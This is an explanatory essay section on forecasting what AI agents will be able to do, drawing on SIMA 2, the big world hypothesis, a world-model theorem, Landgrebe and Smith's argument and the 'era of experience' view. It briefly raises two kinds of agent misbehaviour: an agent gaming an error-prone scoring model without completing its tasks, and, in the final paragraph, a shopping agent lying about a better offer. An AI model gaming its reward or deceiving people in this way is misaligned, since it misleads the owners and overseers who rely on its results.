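Newer systems can invent tasks instead of drawing them from a generator that people wrote. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays three-dimensional games with a simulated keyboard and mouse. In the self-improvement experiments, one AI model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another model scores the attempts. The paper reports that the agent learned new skills this way in environments it hadn't trained on, including photorealistic worlds that another AI system generated.

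A forecaster can't inspect the training tasks in advance because they don't exist yet. The scores are also less reliable if the scoring model makes mistakes, since the agent could learn to get high scores without completing the tasks. A fixed outside test avoids both problems. DeepMind's team also tested the agent on 50 Minecraft tasks, each with 15 different starting conditions, which later versions could repeat.

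A fixed test can't measure a skill that nobody thought to include. *TerraLingua* (2026) studies groups of language-model agents without preset objectives. It notes that open-ended systems produce novelty in ways researchers can't fully anticipate, and it uses an AI "anthropologist" to interpret the agents' behaviour afterwards. Before the fifth stage of hide-and-seek, a forecaster would have been unlikely to ask when seekers would surf on boxes. But the forecaster could have asked a more general question, such as whether the researchers would report another new strategy within 500 million games.

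Forecasting is easier when researchers can define the new ability beforehand. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) proposes a strict test for such forecasts, in which the forecaster must state when an ability will appear and how uncertain that estimate is. The test also includes training runs in which researchers have made the ability impossible, for instance by removing the necessary data, to measure how often a method raises a false alarm. This can show whether a warning sign works for a known ability, but not when an ability that nobody has described will appear.

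### The big world hypothesis

The big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024, is that the world is larger than any agent in it. An agent that can't store the best response to every situation should keep adapting to its current situation.

Suppose a market has 10,000 sellers, of whom 100 are active each week, and a shopping agent can keep notes on only 100. Half of each week's active sellers were also active the week before, and the rest are a random selection. Notes kept from the first week will eventually cover only about one of the 100 active sellers, while notes rewritten every week will cover about 50. If the agent could keep notes on all 10,000 sellers, it would need to update them much less, unless the sellers also changed their behaviour.

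*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises the idea mathematically. It treats an agent as a small program running inside a larger computation that also contains its environment. However large a developer makes the agent, it always has less capacity than the whole. The paper then defines an objective called interactivity, which rewards behaviour that grows more complex but remains predictable from the agent's past. An agent that stops learning is suboptimal by this measure.

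That conclusion depends partly on the objective, since interactivity rewards continued adaptation. A thermostat is much smaller than the house it heats, but it doesn't need to keep learning to hold a room at 20 degrees. The hypothesis therefore doesn't imply that every fixed agent will fail, or that an adapting agent will succeed. In experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues, standard nonlinear neural networks struggled to keep adapting.

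The main thing the hypothesis suggests for forecasting is that test results can become outdated. A score from March may be a poor guide to an agent's performance in September if the agent has kept learning, or if it has not adapted to changes in the world. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places language models with memory on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents. A shopping agent with a notes file would also fall on this continuum, so a forecast of what it will be able to do should specify what it is allowed to write down and when the developer will test it again.

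### What a competent agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that even a limited agent must know something about how its environment works if it can achieve many different goals. It may not need to know everything. They define a world model as an approximation of P, the probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state.

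The theorem applies to an agent whose chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for goals with up to n steps. For n above 1, the agent's choices alone are enough to reconstruct each probability with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses choices between two incompatible goals. For example, a tester could ask a robot to aim for either at most 30 slips in 100 grips of a wet glass or more than 30. Each goal would require a different first movement, so the tester could see which one the robot chose. A competent robot would choose the more likely outcome. By changing the threshold until the choice switches, the tester could estimate how often the glass slips.

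The table gives the largest possible error when δ is 10%.

| True chance of the event | Goals of up to 11 steps | 101 steps | 1,001 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 points | 7.5 points | 2.4 points |
| 0.1% | 1.5 points | 0.47 points | 0.15 points |

For the rare event, the possible error is larger than the true chance even with goals of 1,001 steps. An agent can therefore be very competent by this standard and know almost nothing about a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts. This gap is serious for a dishwasher robot, because physical failures that nobody has seen yet are often the ones that matter most.

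The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state completely and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of an action's outcomes never change. Kitchens and markets violate these assumptions, because a robot can't see inside a closed cupboard or restore a broken glass, and sellers change their behaviour. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that optimise only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can act perfectly without a world model.

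In practice, it is possible to recover a model from agents less competent than the proof requires. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model from the agents' choices, and its average error fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

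If an environment is too unpredictable to learn, a forecaster shouldn't expect an agent to be reliably good at a wide range of long tasks there. But the theorem can't be used to predict when an agent will learn a learnable environment. It also doesn't require a human to write the model down first, and it doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

### The argument that society is too complex

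Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith draw a much stronger conclusion in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that machines can't match human intelligence and won't master human language or social interaction. Applied to society, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human society is a complex system. Its parts and rules keep changing, and its past isn't a representative sample of its future.
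2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically with enough accuracy to predict its behaviour.
3. A computer can act only on the basis of mathematical models, whether people write them or an algorithm learns them from data.
4. A machine would need an adequate model of society to master it.
5. Machines will therefore never master human society.

The first premise is plausible because markets gain new products, laws and habits, and the agents themselves add to these changes. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) leaves open whether a society made up entirely of AI agents would be more or less predictable than a human one.

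The second premise is true if "enough accuracy" means predicting every event, but a model can be useful while predicting much less. An insurer can't tell which drivers will crash next year, but it can estimate how many will. Even when learning makes daily behaviour chaotic, some long-run averages remain predictable. A shopping agent needs to know which offers usually work, and it can recover from a wrong guess by trying another seller.

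The third premise is reasonable if "model" includes everything in a trained network. But it then supports the argument much less, because a network can learn to take part in a conversation without its developers understanding the conversation mathematically. Language models out-persuaded elite debaters in the text conversations described earlier. This shows that machines can do demanding social tasks without anyone having equations for how people change their minds, though not that they have mastered society.

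One objection to the fourth premise is that people act competently without an adequate mathematical model of society. A good negotiator can't predict next year's prices or write down a theory of the person across the table. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that people have evolved abilities that a computer can't reproduce. By contrast, Brooks proposed in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can come from constant interaction with the world, without an internal representation of it.

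The world-model theorem strengthens the objection. If people meet its standard of competence, their brains must contain a fairly accurate model, so such a model is possible. If people don't meet the standard, a machine can match them without meeting it either. The theorem's assumptions don't hold for society, so this reasoning isn't a proof, but it does show that limits on prediction alone don't establish that machines will do worse than people. Landgrebe and Smith also need to show that a brain can do something useful that a trained machine cannot, which is a separate claim from saying that society is complex.

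Their argument is therefore a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts of society, but a poor basis for predicting what agents will never do.

### Learning beyond human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that agents will learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, and that this experience will eventually far exceed the human data that current systems use. An agent can discover things no person knows by trying actions and seeing what works, but it has little chance of doing so if it only imitates people. They expect such agents to learn over long periods from rewards such as a measured change in someone's health or an exam result.

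One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more by practising with a program that checks proofs. AlphaZero learned to play board games without using any human games.

These examples are strong evidence that agents can learn from experience to outperform human demonstrations when practice is quick and success is easy to check. They are weaker evidence about homes and markets, where practice is slower and success is harder to judge. SIMA 2 is an intermediate case because it improves through its own practice but was originally trained mostly on data from people playing games.

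If Silver and Sutton are right, forecasters shouldn't assume that the skill of human demonstrators or the supply of human data limits what agents can do. But to predict how soon an agent will surpass human demonstrators in a particular setting, they would still need results from agents learning in that setting.

### Predicting the winner and predicting the moves

Agents that surpass people will probably do things people don't expect, but some of their results can still be predictable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with chess. An amateur playing someone rated 400 Elo points higher can be fairly confident that she will lose, but she can't predict her opponent's moves nearly as well. If she could always predict them, she could play those moves herself and would be just as strong.

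Guessing some of the moves correctly is not enough to predict a whole game. An amateur with a 50% chance of guessing each move has about a one in a trillion chance of guessing 40 in a row. According to Hughes and colleagues, AlphaGo played moves that even human professionals would have been unlikely to choose, yet it beat the best of them.

We can forecast the winner of a chess game because chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and because the players have ratings from earlier games. The forecast can still fail when a player faces an unusual opponent, as when the Go program KataGo lost to a much weaker program. A negotiation is harder to forecast in this way because people may not agree on who won.

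For some purposes, how an agent gets a result matters as much as the result itself. A forecast that a shopping agent will save its owner 12% could be correct whether the agent waits for a lower price, finds listings that other buyers missed, or lies about having a better offer. An owner who would object to lying needs the developer to test for it separately.
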